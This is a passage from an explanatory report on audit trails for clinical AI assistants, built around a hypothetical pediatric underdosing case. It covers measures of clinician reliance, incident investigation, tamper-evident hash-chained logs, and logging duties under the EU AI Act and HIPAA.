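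**Time on screen** can show that a clinician did not review an answer, but not that they did. At four words a second, a 200-word answer takes 50 seconds to read, so a clinician who accepts it after three seconds has not read it all. The recommendation in the pneumonia case takes about four seconds to read, and the other 67 seconds on screen do not show that the clinician considered it. More time may not improve decisions either. In the Madrid simulation, Cusacovich and colleagues found no independent association between the length of a consultation and the accuracy of the diagnosis, though they timed the whole consultation, not the reading of the advice. A clinic should use very short times to find answers that clinicians are not reading, but should not treat long times as proof of care.

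**Opening a source** is weaker evidence of judgement than it seems. Every physician in the CORA study had to rate each cited text before giving a final answer, so a log would have recorded every source as reviewed in all 736 decisions. Yet when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a correct one in 15 of 23 cases.

A better sign of judgement is a check the clinician makes outside the assistant. Noori and colleagues suggest that the record of outcomes include traces of what a clinician does in the EHR after viewing an AI output. If the clinical officer had opened the child's growth chart between the recommendation and the order, that would suggest an attempt to verify the weight. The log would have to distinguish the officer opening the chart from the assistant looking it up, and it still wouldn't show whether the officer weighed the child, which is the most useful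 check.

**The clinician's own assessment**, recorded before the advice appears, is the only item in the table that shows, in routine care, what the clinician would have done without the advice. If the clinical officer had entered "three tablets", seen the advice and ordered two, the log would show that the officer had abandoned a correct decision. If the officer had entered "two tablets", the log would show that the advice hadn't changed the order. An ordinary log would record both cases as an acceptance.

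Deciding first may also improve the decision, and *Trusting the Tool* lists it among the measures that reduce over-reliance. But it takes time. The CORA study allowed 20 to 30 minutes for 16 questions, or one to two minutes each, including rating the sources. A nurse with 60 patients a day cannot spend that long on every recommendation. A clinic could ask for a first assessment in a small random sample of visits and for a few high-risk decisions, with an exemption for emergencies. Clinicians also need to know who will read these entries. If a manager can use a wrong first answer against them, they will enter something vague.

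Edits show that the clinician changed the text, but not that they checked the part that mattered. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots almost always needed to edit AI-drafted replies before sending them. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own messages, so some of the editing may have been shortening. A correction to a dose, date or allergy is much better evidence of judgement than a large number of changed words, especially if the chart supports the correction. The absence of edits is ambiguous because a correct draft needs none.

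### Test cases with known errors

A clinic can measure directly how often its staff catch errors by giving them cases with advice known to be wrong, as in the experiments above. Some cases should have correct advice, because otherwise a clinician who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

Small sets give only rough estimates, for the same reason that Penda's audit of 99 outputs did. A clinician who catches 10 out of 10 planted errors might still miss one in four, because the lower bound on the detection rate is 0.05^(1/10) = 74%. For 30 out of 30, it is 90%. At the pace of the CORA study, thirty wrong cases, plus the correct ones to mix them with, would take each clinician well over an hour. Pooling the results of 20 clinicians with five wrong cases each gives a useful estimate for the clinic with much less work, but five cases are too few to judge any one clinician fairly.

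The clinic should run tests with planted errors on invented patients, in a separate training system. Planting a wrong dose in a real consultation would be more realistic, but the clinician could give the parent the wrong instructions before the order is blocked, and the block might fail to stop the order reaching the pharmacy. The patient would also not have agreed to take part. Staff should know in advance that tests take place, but not which cases contain errors.

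Testing people this way is safe but less realistic than observing them at work. People who know they are being tested may look harder for errors. Errors are also common in tests, appearing in half of the cases in the trial in Pakistan. In a clinic where only one recommendation in 100 is wrong, staff have less reason to stay alert, so a test score probably overestimates how many errors they catch at work.

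Test cases are most useful for comparing designs of the assistant. The clinic in the pneumonia case could show half its staff the recommendation with the date the patient was weighed, and the other half the same recommendation without it. If 70% caught the error with the date and 10% without it (invented figures), the clinic would know that the screen needs changing, and it would make little sense to blame the clinical officer for poor judgement.

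### When a response measure becomes a target

All these measures become less reliable once staff know managers judge them by the numbers. If time on screen counts, clinicians can leave the answer open while they do something else. They can meet a quota for overrides by rejecting good advice, as clinician A does. Busy staff will naturally do what the measure rewards, even if they are honest.

Penda's ranking of clinicians by visits left in red is the best documented example, and there is a good case for it. Korom and colleagues report that Penda first reviewed the red alerts and found them to be generally of high quality, so ignoring them was likely to harm patients. Many clinicians were surprised by their position, and without the comparison they might never have realised that they were overlooking alerts their colleagues acted on. Independent physicians also found larger reductions in errors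 after this active encouragement began than before, which suggests that clinicians were not merely clearing flags. The coaching that accompanied the ranking may account for part of that gain.

Whether such pressure does more good than harm depends on how often the alerts are right. Suppose that a share q of red alerts is correct, and that ranking makes clinicians follow more alerts of both kinds equally. If following a correct alert brings an average benefit b and following a wrong one causes an average harm h, the pressure helps patients overall when

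h / b < q / (1 − q)

If 90% of alerts are correct, the right-hand side is 9, so ranking is worthwhile unless a wrong alert does more than nine times as much harm as a correct one does good. If 60% are correct, the limit is 1.5. In Penda's later trial, physicians rated 4.2% of red-alert outputs as unsafe or inappropriate. The limit would be about 23 if all the others were useful, but some were probably safe but pointless, so the true limit would be lower.

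The average can hide a type of alert that is usually wrong, as AI Consult's alerts about injections for vomiting patients may have been. A clinic can reduce the pressure to follow such alerts by having a reviewer check a random sample of visits, counting only the alerts the reviewer confirms, and excluding overrides with a sound reason. It should report the share of wrong alerts that clinicians followed alongside the share of correct ones they ignored. Staff also have less reason to follow alerts against their own judgement if the clinic uses the figures for private coaching and not for pay or discipline.

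A clinic that ranks its staff also has to recheck the quality of the alerts whenever the model or its instructions change. Overrides are often the first sign that an assistant has started to give bad advice. If clinicians have learned that overriding lowers their rank, they could follow hundreds of wrong alerts from a faulty new version, and the left-in-red rate would stay low.

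## How is the audit trail used after a harmful recommendation, and when can it be trusted?

In the pneumonia case, the clinic learned of the problem on 1 June 2026, when the child came back still coughing and a nurse recorded a weight of 16 kg. Someone then had to find out why the dose was too low and whether other children had received wrong doses. The clinic can answer much of this from the audit trail, if it has good reason to trust the records.

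### Investigating the pneumonia case

A clinician first has to examine the child again and decide on further treatment. The clinic should also protect other children the same day, before it knows the full cause. In this case, it would be enough to tell staff to weigh every child before they ask the assistant for a dose.

The clinic should next preserve the records, because ordinary work can destroy them. It should stop any automatic deletion, export the trace of run 51c0 with the change record and the EHR's access log, and ask the provider to keep its own logs. Nurses should enter the 16 kg as a new measurement and leave the 13 kg entry unchanged. The clinical officer should write down what happened while the memory is fresh, since no log records whether the clinic's scales were working on 12 May.

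The investigator can then combine the sources into one timeline:

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2025 | Weight of 13 kg measured | Chart |
| 20 April 2026 | Warning limit for old weights raised from 12 to 18 months | Change record |
| 12 May, 10:04:57 | Assistant fetches 13 kg | Trace |
| 12 May, 10:05:20 | Screen shows two tablets and 13 kg, without a date | Event record |
| 12 May, 10:06:31 | Clinical officer presses "Accept" | Event record |
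| 12 May, 10:07 | Order for two tablets | EHR |
| 1 June | Weight of 16 kg measured | Chart |

The old weight is easy to spot when the measurement date appears next to the lookup time. The child almost certainly weighed at least 14 kg, the minimum for a three-tablet dose, at the first visit on 12 May. The weight on 1 June does not prove this, but a four-year-old is very unlikely to gain 3 kg in 20 days.

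Several things had to go wrong for the child to receive two:

| Possible cause | Evidence | Did it contribute? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The newest weight in the chart was 14 months old | Yes |
| Weight lookup | It accepted a weight of any age | Yes |
| Model | It applied the guideline correctly to 13 kg but did not point out that the child's age called for three tablets | Yes, by omission |
| Display | The answer left out the date of the weight | Probably |
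| Clinical officer | The officer accepted the dose, but the log does not show whether anyone weighed the child | Unclear before an interview |
| Management | The clinic had raised the warning limit three weeks earlier | Probably |

A change to any one of these might have prevented the low dose, so calling one of them the cause would be misleading. Ojewale and colleagues caution that an audit trail establishes the order of events, but not whether one caused another. Rerunning the saved prompt with 16 kg can test the effect of the weight, but not whether the officer would have noticed a date on the screen or heeded a warning.

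The search for other affected children should cover every child's dose since the assistant's launch and select those calculated from a weight more than three months old. Starting at 20 April, when the change record shows that the assistant stopped warning about weights 12 to 18 months old, would miss earlier doses based on weights between three and 12 months old, because the assistant had never warned about those.

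Suppose the search finds 240 such doses, and clinicians ordered 200 of them as recommended. The clinic can compare each of those 200 with the dose for the child's age. If the doses differ for 50 children, it should call those families first, along with those of infants and children who are still taking the medicine. Age is only a rough guide to weight, so the clinic should also check the other 150. The investigator should read a random sample of the doses that the search left out, in case it missed any that belong.

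On 8 June the clinic instructed the model to state the date of any weight used for a dose. That is a weak fix on its own, because the model may not always follow the instruction and a busy clinician may not notice the date. Restricting the weight lookup to the past three months would be stronger, because the assistant could not calculate a dose without a recent weight.

The family should hear that the dose was too low, how that happened and which symptoms to watch for. The clinical officer should see the findings and have a chance to correct them before the clinic circulates them. The provider needs the trace because other customers may use the same weight lookup. The law also requires some incidents to be reported.

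**Checking the fix.** Before releasing the new instructions, the clinic could run the saved request with them 20 times. If the assistant states the date in all 20 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, by the calculation used for Penda's audit of 99 outputs. An age limit enforced by ordinary software gives the same result each time, so a few tests on either side of the limit are enough.

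After release, the share of doses based on old weights should fall. But staff who cannot get a dose without a recent weight may type in a guess, which the log would record as a new measurement. A sudden rise in round numbers would suggest guessing, but only reweighing a few children would check the recorded weights directly.

### Penda's review of patient safety reports

Penda Health has a method for deciding what part AI Consult played in an incident. Since 2020, any staff member has been able to file a patient safety report. The customer service team often files one after hearing from a patient. Reports also cover near misses and unavoidable harm, such as a reaction caused by an unknown drug allergy.

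In the 2025 study, Korom and colleagues asked of each report from the group with the tool whether the advice had caused the harm, failed to prevent it, or could have prevented it if the clinician had seen and followed it. For the group in shadow mode, they asked whether the hidden alerts could have prevented the harm. There were 12 reports in total:

| Finding | With the tool | Shadow mode |
|---|---|---|
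| The advice caused harm | 0 | Not applicable |
| Alerts could have prevented or reduced harm if seen and followed | 3 | 3 |
| The tool failed to suggest a safer alternative | 3 | 0 |
| The tool could not have helped, for example because the notes lacked the necessary detail | 1 | 2 |

The two patients who died, one in each group, were the infant with low oxygen saturation and the young adult with chest pain described earlier. Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable with correct use of the tool.

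The method is useful because the remedy depends on the answer. If the advice was harmful, the assistant needs to be changed or withdrawn. If the advice was good but nobody followed it, it needs to be displayed better or users need better training. If the notes contained too little information, even a perfect model could not have helped.

The findings are weaker than they look. None of the seven reports from clinicians who had the tool described a problem caused by its advice, but with so few reports, the true share could be as high as 35%. Staff also report only the problems they notice. They filed twelve reports in almost 40,000 visits, or about three per 10,000, whereas the physicians who reviewed charts found treatment errors in about half of all visits. A clinic that relied on reports would miss nearly all of these errors, including any that the assistant caused.

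Hindsight affects the judgement that an alert "could have prevented" harm. In shadow mode, about 40% of all visits ended with a red alert, so about two of the five reports in that group would have had one by chance. The reviewers checked whether the alerts concerned the actual lapse, which makes coincidence less likely, but they knew how each case had ended. A stricter review would mix the same alerts with alerts from visits that went well and show them to someone who did not know the outcomes.

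In the pneumonia case, the advice contributed to the low dose, but it is unclear whether the low dose caused the lasting cough. A review form should have separate questions about whether the advice affected the treatment and whether the treatment caused the harm. It should also have a question about what the clinician would probably have done without the assistant, which reviewers could answer, for example, by checking how they dosed other children before the assistant was launched.

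### Why the US Department of Veterans Affairs found no AI incidents

Penda could do this review because it had stored the tool's outputs for each visit. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, has no comparable record for its chatbots.

The VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), an independent watchdog, reviewed two general-purpose chatbots that staff are allowed to use with patient information, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), published on 11 June, found that the VA cannot tag or trace text that the chatbots generate. The inspectors also searched the VA's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and found no mention of AI.

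This is weak evidence about safety, because the reporting form had no category for AI and a person filing a report may not know that a chatbot was involved. The patient safety centre's AI lead told the inspectors that a manager might classify an incident by what happened to the patient, without mentioning the tool. Staff were using the chatbots for clinical work. VA OIG classed 79 of 135 prompts that staff had shared in an internal app as clinical, including 56 for writing notes and 17 for summaries. But the VA could not measure how widely staff used the tools in patient care.

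In January, VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a preliminary memo, had warned that the VA's health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. Neither document describes a patient harmed by a chatbot, but they report that the VA would have had trouble detecting such a case.

VA leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for their own use. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a chatbot writes new text, such as a note for the patient's chart. The VA already required testing and continuous monitoring for another tool, Ambient AI Scribe, which drafts notes from recorded visits. Most of the clinical prompts that staff had shared served a similar purpose without those safeguards.

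The VA's health service accepted two of the three recommendations and agreed in principle with the third, which asks it to define permissible uses. It set a target date of April 2027 for all three and plans to add an AI category to its reporting system. That category will help only when the person filing the report knows that someone used AI, so it cannot replace labeling AI-generated text.

### Unapproved chatbots

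The VA had at least approved its two chatbots. If a clinician asks a public chatbot on a personal phone and types the answer into the chart, the clinic's logs have no record of the exchange. The chart entry would also lack HL7's label for AI content.

It is unclear how common this is. An American Medical Association survey found that more than 80% of US physicians used AI at work in 2026, up from 38% in 2023, according to Pennic (2026), in *AMA Survey*. That figure does not separate approved from unapproved tools.

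Unlogged use can also distort an investigation of the approved assistant. Suppose the clinical officer had doubted the two tablets, asked a chatbot on a phone and received the same answer. The log would show that the officer accepted the recommendation quickly and would omit the second opinion.

A clinic can block chatbots on its own computers, but not on personal phones. It will probably achieve more by offering an approved assistant that is just as fast and easy to use, and by adding a box to the chart for "I used another AI tool". Investigators should ask about other tools in every interview. Staff are more likely to answer honestly if they will not be punished for what they disclose. The VA's plan includes penalties for inappropriate use, which may deter some risky behaviour but also give staff a reason to hide such use.

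### Who owns the review, and who can switch the assistant off?

At the VA, the teams that supported the chatbots had hardly involved the patient safety centre. One VA leader said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". Individual users can check their own answers, but none of them can see a pattern across hundreds of clinics, so someone has to be responsible for looking for one.

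In October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), a US doctors' organisation, published non-binding guidance on AI systems that perform clinical functions. According to Kallur's summary, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, the guidance bases each party's accountability on its authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. In the pneumonia case, this would make the clinic's management accountable for the warning limit, and the clinical officer accountable for what the officer could see and do in the room.

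A named clinician with access to the logs and paid time to read them should lead the review. The person who built the assistant and the clinician who treated the patient should give evidence but not lead, since both have a stake in the result. A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in April proposes weekly, fortnightly or monthly meetings to review the outcomes of all patients whose care involved AI recommendations. This would be impossible in practice for an assistant that staff use in every visit. A network with 1,000 visits a day could instead discuss the serious incidents and a random sample of visits.

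Stopping the assistant should require less authority than restarting it. A nurse in charge who sees it recommend a dangerous dose at night should be able to switch off dose recommendations without asking anyone. Restarting them should require the clinical lead's approval and a record of what changed. Ojewale and colleagues recommend that the audit trail record who can modify the system or return it to an earlier version. The clinic should test the switch in advance, because only the provider can turn off some assistants.

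Switching the tool off can also lead to errors. At Penda's estimated rate of one treatment error prevented in every 13.9 visits, a clinic with 100 visits a week would expect about seven more errors during a week without the tool. This estimate comes from chart reviews and may be too high, but it is a reason to switch off only the affected functions. In the pneumonia case, the clinic could stop the dose calculations, hand out the printed dosing chart and keep the summaries running.

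### Recording approvals and other decisions

Ordinary software logs rarely record why someone allowed a risky change, so Ojewale and colleagues propose storing human decisions in the same trail as technical events. They define three types of decision. An approval authorises something, such as releasing a new version. A risk waiver allows a departure from the usual safeguards, within a set scope or time. An attestation is a signed statement, for example that testing is complete.

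Each record contains the decision's owner, the reason, its scope and conditions, and links to the evidence. If the clinic had treated its higher warning limit as a waiver, the record might have looked like this (invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Risk waiver |
| Owner | Clinic manager |
| Decision | Warn about weights older than 18 months instead of 12 |
| Reason | Staff complained of too many warnings |
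| Condition | Expires on 11 May 2026 unless renewed |
| Evidence | Number of warnings in March; no check of doses |

The last two rows are the most valuable. Filling in the evidence would have made the manager acknowledge that nobody had checked what the warnings were preventing. An expiry date of 11 May would have restored the old limit a day before the child's visit.

Ojewale and colleagues list what to record about an incident: when someone detected the problem, who assessed it, what evidence they used, what they decided and what remains to be done. Any later release of the assistant should link to the reason for the change, a new evaluation and an approval. A reviewer can then check whether the clinic kept the promises it made after the incident.

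The researchers have built a small open-source prototype in Python to show that this is feasible. It is still unclear whether busy managers would write honest reasons or paste in the same sentence each time.

### What makes a record credible

A record that software wrote automatically at the time is more credible to an outsider than one a person wrote after learning a patient had been harmed. Automatic logging also prevents staff from recording only the cases that went well. People still have to enter some information, such as the reason for an override, and the log should mark these entries as their statements.

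The clocks of the systems that keep the logs must agree. If the EHR's clock had been two minutes slow on 12 May, it would have stamped the 10:07 order as 10:05, apparently before the recommendation appeared at 10:05:20, and the clinical officer would seem to have chosen two tablets independently. Computers can correct their clocks automatically over a network. A tablet that works offline should record how far its clock differs from the server's each time it reconnects, so that an investigator can adjust the times.

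The log should also be kept in a separate system where the assistant can add records but cannot change or delete them. The people who run the assistant should not control that system, because they may be the ones under investigation. A small clinic could send its records to the network's head office or to another organisation it trusts.

The log must also show who used the assistant. Balonis (2026), in *Clinical AI's Liability Question Is Really an Access Question*, describes hospitals where AI tools read charts through a shared service account, so the log identifies the account but not a person. Balonis is head of information security at Kiteworks, a software vendor. In the company's survey of 459 security, compliance and technology professionals, half said they could not produce a complete record of AI data access within one business day. The vendor has an interest in such results, but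 any clinic can test itself by timing how long it takes to assemble the full record for a random visit from last month.

### A hash chain with three records

A hash chain links the hashes of stored records so that an auditor can detect changes. The software calculates each hash from the new record and the hash before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

Here H is the hash function and hₙ is the hash of record n. The table shows three records from the pneumonia case, with invented and shortened hashes. Ojewale and colleagues' software uses a function called SHA-256, and its hashes have 64 characters.

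| Record | Content | Original hash | Hash after someone changes 13 kg to 16 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weight lookup returned 13 kg | a41c | c83f |
| 2 | Screen showed two tablets | 9e07 | 1b6e |
| 3 | Clinical officer pressed "Accept" | 52bd | f0d2 |

Someone at the clinic might make this change to blame the model, since two tablets would be the wrong answer for a 16 kg child. If they edit record 1 and leave the hashes alone, an auditor who recalculates the first hash will get c83f instead of the stored a41c. If they also replace that hash, record 2's hash will no longer match, because it was calculated from a41c. To hide the edit, they would have to recalculate every later hash in the log.

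A person with full control of the log can do that, and the forged chain will pass the check. Keeping a copy of the latest hash where that person cannot reach it makes the forgery detectable. If the clinic had sent 52bd to the provider on the evening of 12 May, the forged chain's final hash, f0d2, would not match the provider's copy. Ojewale and colleagues suggest using an outside timestamping service for this, and digital signatures to show which organisation wrote each record.

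The outside copy also helps detect deletion at the end of the log. If someone removes record 3, records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain, with no sign that the acceptance ever existed. Only a hash or record count kept elsewhere can reveal the loss.

Clinics that work offline have a further weakness, because a record on a tablet is unprotected until it joins a hash chain. The tablet can build its own chain and send the latest hash when it connects, but anyone who controls the tablet could rewrite the records before it connects.

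### What a hash chain cannot show

A hash chain protects whatever the software wrote, even if it is wrong. If the nurse had misread the scales in March 2025, the chain would have preserved the wrong weight. It would also preserve a record that the assistant displayed a warning, even if a fault had kept the warning off the screen. An investigator has to check such entries against other evidence, such as a screenshot from the same software version or the memory of the people in the room.

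The chain also can't show that everything was recorded, because a tool that nobody connected to the log leaves no gap in it. The best protection is to compare the log with records that someone else keeps for another reason. If the provider bills the clinic for 10,240 model calls in a month and the log contains 10,100, then 140 are missing from the log. The EHR's own log of chart requests and the pharmacy's list of medicines can be used in the same way, but none of these records would reveal that someone used a chatbot on a personal phone.

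Clinics with little money should spend it on complete records and a copy stored outside the clinic before they buy elaborate cryptography. Investigations will probably fail more often because nobody recorded a detail, such as the date a patient was weighed, than because somebody forged it.

### How the log can help or hurt in a dispute

If the family seeks compensation, the same records can help and hurt each party:

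| Party | Helpful evidence | Damaging evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical officer | The screen left out the date of the weight | The officer accepted the dose with the child in the room to be weighed |
| Clinic network | It traced other children and corrected the fault within a week | It had raised the warning limit without checking doses |
| Provider | The model gave the guideline dose for the weight it received | The model had the date and the child's age but did not point out the problem |

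No party can safely present only the parts of the record that favour it. The same record that supports the provider also includes the date its model left out.

In its release of 29 October 2026, the AMA "calls for clear accountability to protect patients". Its framework gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Earlier that month, the AMA's guidance on AI that performs clinical functions stated that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". A hospital that followed this principle would need monitoring records to justify keeping an assistant in use.

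On 9 November, the AMA's House of Delegates, which sets its policy, went further by adopting a policy to seek laws that protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The policy also puts liability on the vendor, manufacturer or distributor when a defective product harms a patient. These are the positions of a doctors' organisation, not law, and they have no force in a country such as Kenya.

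Even if they became law, they would not settle the pneumonia case. The officer followed the advice, so protection for people who decline it would not apply. Whether the product was defective depends on who was responsible for each part. The provider may have designed a weight lookup with no age limit, but the clinic chose the warning limit. An audit trail that records who controlled each setting would be more useful here than one that records only the assistant's answers.

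Another AMA policy calls for "transparent, auditable data" on a tool's safety and efficacy, according to Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. Such data could show how often an assistant gives wrong doses, but settling a dispute about one child also requires the record of that child's visit.

An indemnification clause in a contract can make one party pay for claims against another, even when the log suggests that the other party was at fault. If the clinic had agreed to indemnify the provider, it might have to pay even for a fault that the trace placed in the provider's software. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the AMA's October framework targets such clauses in vendors' contracts. A deployer should read any indemnification clause before signing and secure the right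 to obtain the provider's logs after an incident.

Detailed logs also create evidence that an organisation knew about a danger. If the clinic's dashboard had shown a growing share of old weights since February and nobody had acted, the family's lawyer could use that against the clinic. Some managers may avoid measuring because of this risk, but without records the clinic could not show that it had warned staff or that the clinical officer had never seen the date, or find the other children who had received the wrong dose.

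## What do laws and official guidance require?

A clinic may have a legal duty to keep records even if they could be used as evidence against it. US law already requires hospitals to record activity in systems that hold patient data, and the European Union's AI Act will require automatic logs from many clinical assistants. Neither law specifies what the record of an LLM's recommendation must contain, so a hospital could comply with both and still be unable to explain a wrong dose. One US rule lists what to record about a clinician's response to advice, but it probably doesn't cover advice from an LLM.

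### When an assistant is high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its logging and monitoring duties only to "high-risk" systems. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes the changes the EU made in July 2026.

Most clinical assistants that count as high-risk under the EU AI Act will do so because of product safety law. An assistant is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, under a law listed in Annex I of the Act, and if that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The Medical Device Regulation is one of the listed laws, and it generally requires an outside assessment of software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment.

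Annex III adds a list of sensitive uses, few of which concern health care. It includes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, but not systems that answer a clinician's questions about treatment.

| Use | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial assistant sold to recommend doses | Yes | Medical device that needs an outside assessment |
| Assistant that a hospital built for its own use | Unclear | The device rules may not require an outside assessment |
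| Tool that only finds and displays chart documents | Probably not | May not be a medical device |
| System that sorts emergency patients by urgency | Yes | Annex III, emergency triage |
| AI system that evaluates clinicians' performance | Yes | Annex III, management of workers |

The second row matters for hospitals such as Saint-Luc in Brussels, which notified its assistant as an in-house device. The Medical Device Regulation lets hospitals make devices for their own use without an outside assessment if they meet certain conditions. As the AI Act is worded, such an assistant might fall outside the high-risk category even if it did the same job as a commercial product. A hospital should take legal advice before relying on this reading.

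Whether a system is high-risk also depends on the provider's stated purpose. Under the Act, this includes what the provider says in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material, so advertising diagnoses in a brochure could undermine a claim that the product is only a search tool. A deployer, such as a hospital, that adapts a general-purpose chatbot for treatment decisions takes on the legal duties of a provider if the change makes the chatbot high-risk.

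The last row could apply to an EU clinic that ranks its staff as Penda did. If the clinic used an AI system to evaluate clinicians by their unresolved alerts, that use might be high-risk regardless of how the assistant that produced the alerts is classified.

### What the AI Act requires of logs

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. They must be able to log events that help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use.

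It is easy to misread the article as a list of compulsory fields. The European Commission's *Article 12*, the official online text, does contain such a list in its third paragraph:

- the start and end of each use
- the reference database that the system checked
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

But this paragraph covers only remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. A clinical assistant that logged these four items would gain no legal protection from the list, and its log would still lack the prompt, answer and model version.

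For clinical systems, the standard depends on what the log is for. In the pneumonia case, nobody could tell from a log without the date of the child's weight that the assistant was calculating doses from old measurements. Dosing from old weights is a situation that may lead to risk, which is a strong argument that Article 12 requires the date. A provider could reply that the article never mentions input data for such systems. Technical standards may settle the point, but until then a deployer should put the fields it needs in the contract.

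A product's default settings can also leave a gap. Article 12 concerns what the system can record, and the duty to keep logs covers only those the system has generated. If an assistant can log prompts but this is switched off, as it is by default in OpenTelemetry's conventions, a clinic might keep every log it has and still have no prompts. Article 13 helps somewhat by requiring the provider's instructions to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

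Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. If the assistant runs on the provider's servers and the clinic receives no copy of the logs, the clinic may have nothing to keep and would depend on the provider to preserve the evidence.

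A six-month minimum is short for a medical dispute. If these rules had applied to the pneumonia case, the clinic could have deleted the records of 12 May 2026 after 12 November, unless another law required it to keep them. A family that complained in December might have found the records gone. How much longer a clinic should keep its logs depends on other laws and on the risk to privacy.

Providers must keep a different set of documents for ten years after they put the system on the market. These include the technical documentation, which describes relevant changes the provider made to the system. An investigator in 2030 might therefore learn how the model worked in May 2026 but not what it recommended for one child. The provider's documents might also omit changes the clinic made, such as raising the warning limit for old weights.

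### Human oversight, monitoring and incidents

Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop it safely. The article mentions automation bias. It does not require a log of each approval or override. A recorded approval would be weak evidence that the person exercised judgement. The requirement that two people separately confirm a result applies only to remote biometric identification.

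Article 26 gives the deployer several duties that bear directly on the pneumonia case:

- **People.** The clinic must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A clinical officer who could not reach anyone able to switch off a faulty function might lack that authority.
- **Input data.** Where the clinic controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A weight from 14 months earlier is hard to defend as relevant to a child's dose today.
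- **Monitoring.** The clinic must monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions and inform the provider where relevant. Vague instructions would make this a weak duty.
- **Staff.** An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace.

If the clinic has reason to believe that normal use of the system may present a risk, as the Act defines it, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. If the clinic identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Under the Act, serious incidents include death and serious harm to a person's health. A lingering cough would probably not qualify, but a fault that caused many children to receive low doses could still require the clinic to suspend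 the dose calculations.

Article 72 requires the provider to run a post-market monitoring system, which the Act defines as collecting and reviewing experience from use to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. The provider needs the deployer's help to do this, because it may never learn a child's true weight, which the clinic can measure. The clinic also needs the provider, which can compare clinics and check whether the same fault occurs elsewhere.

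### The postponed dates

The high-risk rules were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

The duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, such as medical devices. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* lists both dates. Older guides that give August 2026 or August 2027 are out of date.

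Article 72 is in a different chapter of the Act, which the EU did not postpone, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. In practice it does not yet cover any system, because it concerns only high-risk systems and the rules that define them are not yet in force.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An LLM assistant may not stay exempt for long because providers often replace models, though it is unclear whether a new model always counts as a significant design change. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same, so a public hospital should check whether it counts as a public authority.

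### Medical devices remain under the Act

MedTech Europe, the medical device industry's association, says in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that it wanted a single path to compliance through the existing device rules, not just a delay. The May negotiations produced an exemption for industrial AI but not for medical devices. The amended Act moves machinery to a part of Annex I where few of the Act's provisions apply directly, but leaves medical devices where they were.

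The industry may still get part of what it wanted, because a new provision, Article 2(13), allows the EU to limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these limits by 2 August 2027.

That range includes Article 12 on logging and Article 19 on the provider's retention of logs, but not Article 26 or Article 72. The Commission could therefore reduce the provider's duty to build a log while leaving intact the hospital's duty to keep it, but only if the overall level of protection stays the same. Device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their products and report serious incidents, but it is debatable whether this protects patients as well as an automatic record of each use does.

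The EU is also discussing a larger change. In December 2025, the Commission proposed making the device rules the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026), which was written before the Omnibus became law. A hospital that signs a long contract now should include a requirement that the provider supply logs whatever the EU decides.

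### HIPAA's audit controls

In the United States, the main rule on logs is the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). It covers healthcare providers that bill electronically, health insurers, and contractors that handle patient data for them. All three groups must have hardware, software or procedures that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic patient data, and must regularly review records such as audit logs and access reports.

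This rule applies to an LLM assistant that reads patients' charts. If the assistant fetched the child's weight, the hospital should have a record of the access. But the rule is meant to protect data and doesn't list the fields to record. It doesn't expressly require a hospital to log the model's version, the guideline it retrieved, the recommendation or the clinician's response, so an ordinary EHR access log could satisfy an inspector.

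HIPAA requires organisations to keep certain documentation for six years, including their security policies and records of actions it requires them to document. It sets no separate period for raw logs, so it is unclear whether the six-year requirement applies to them.

### The American rule on decision support

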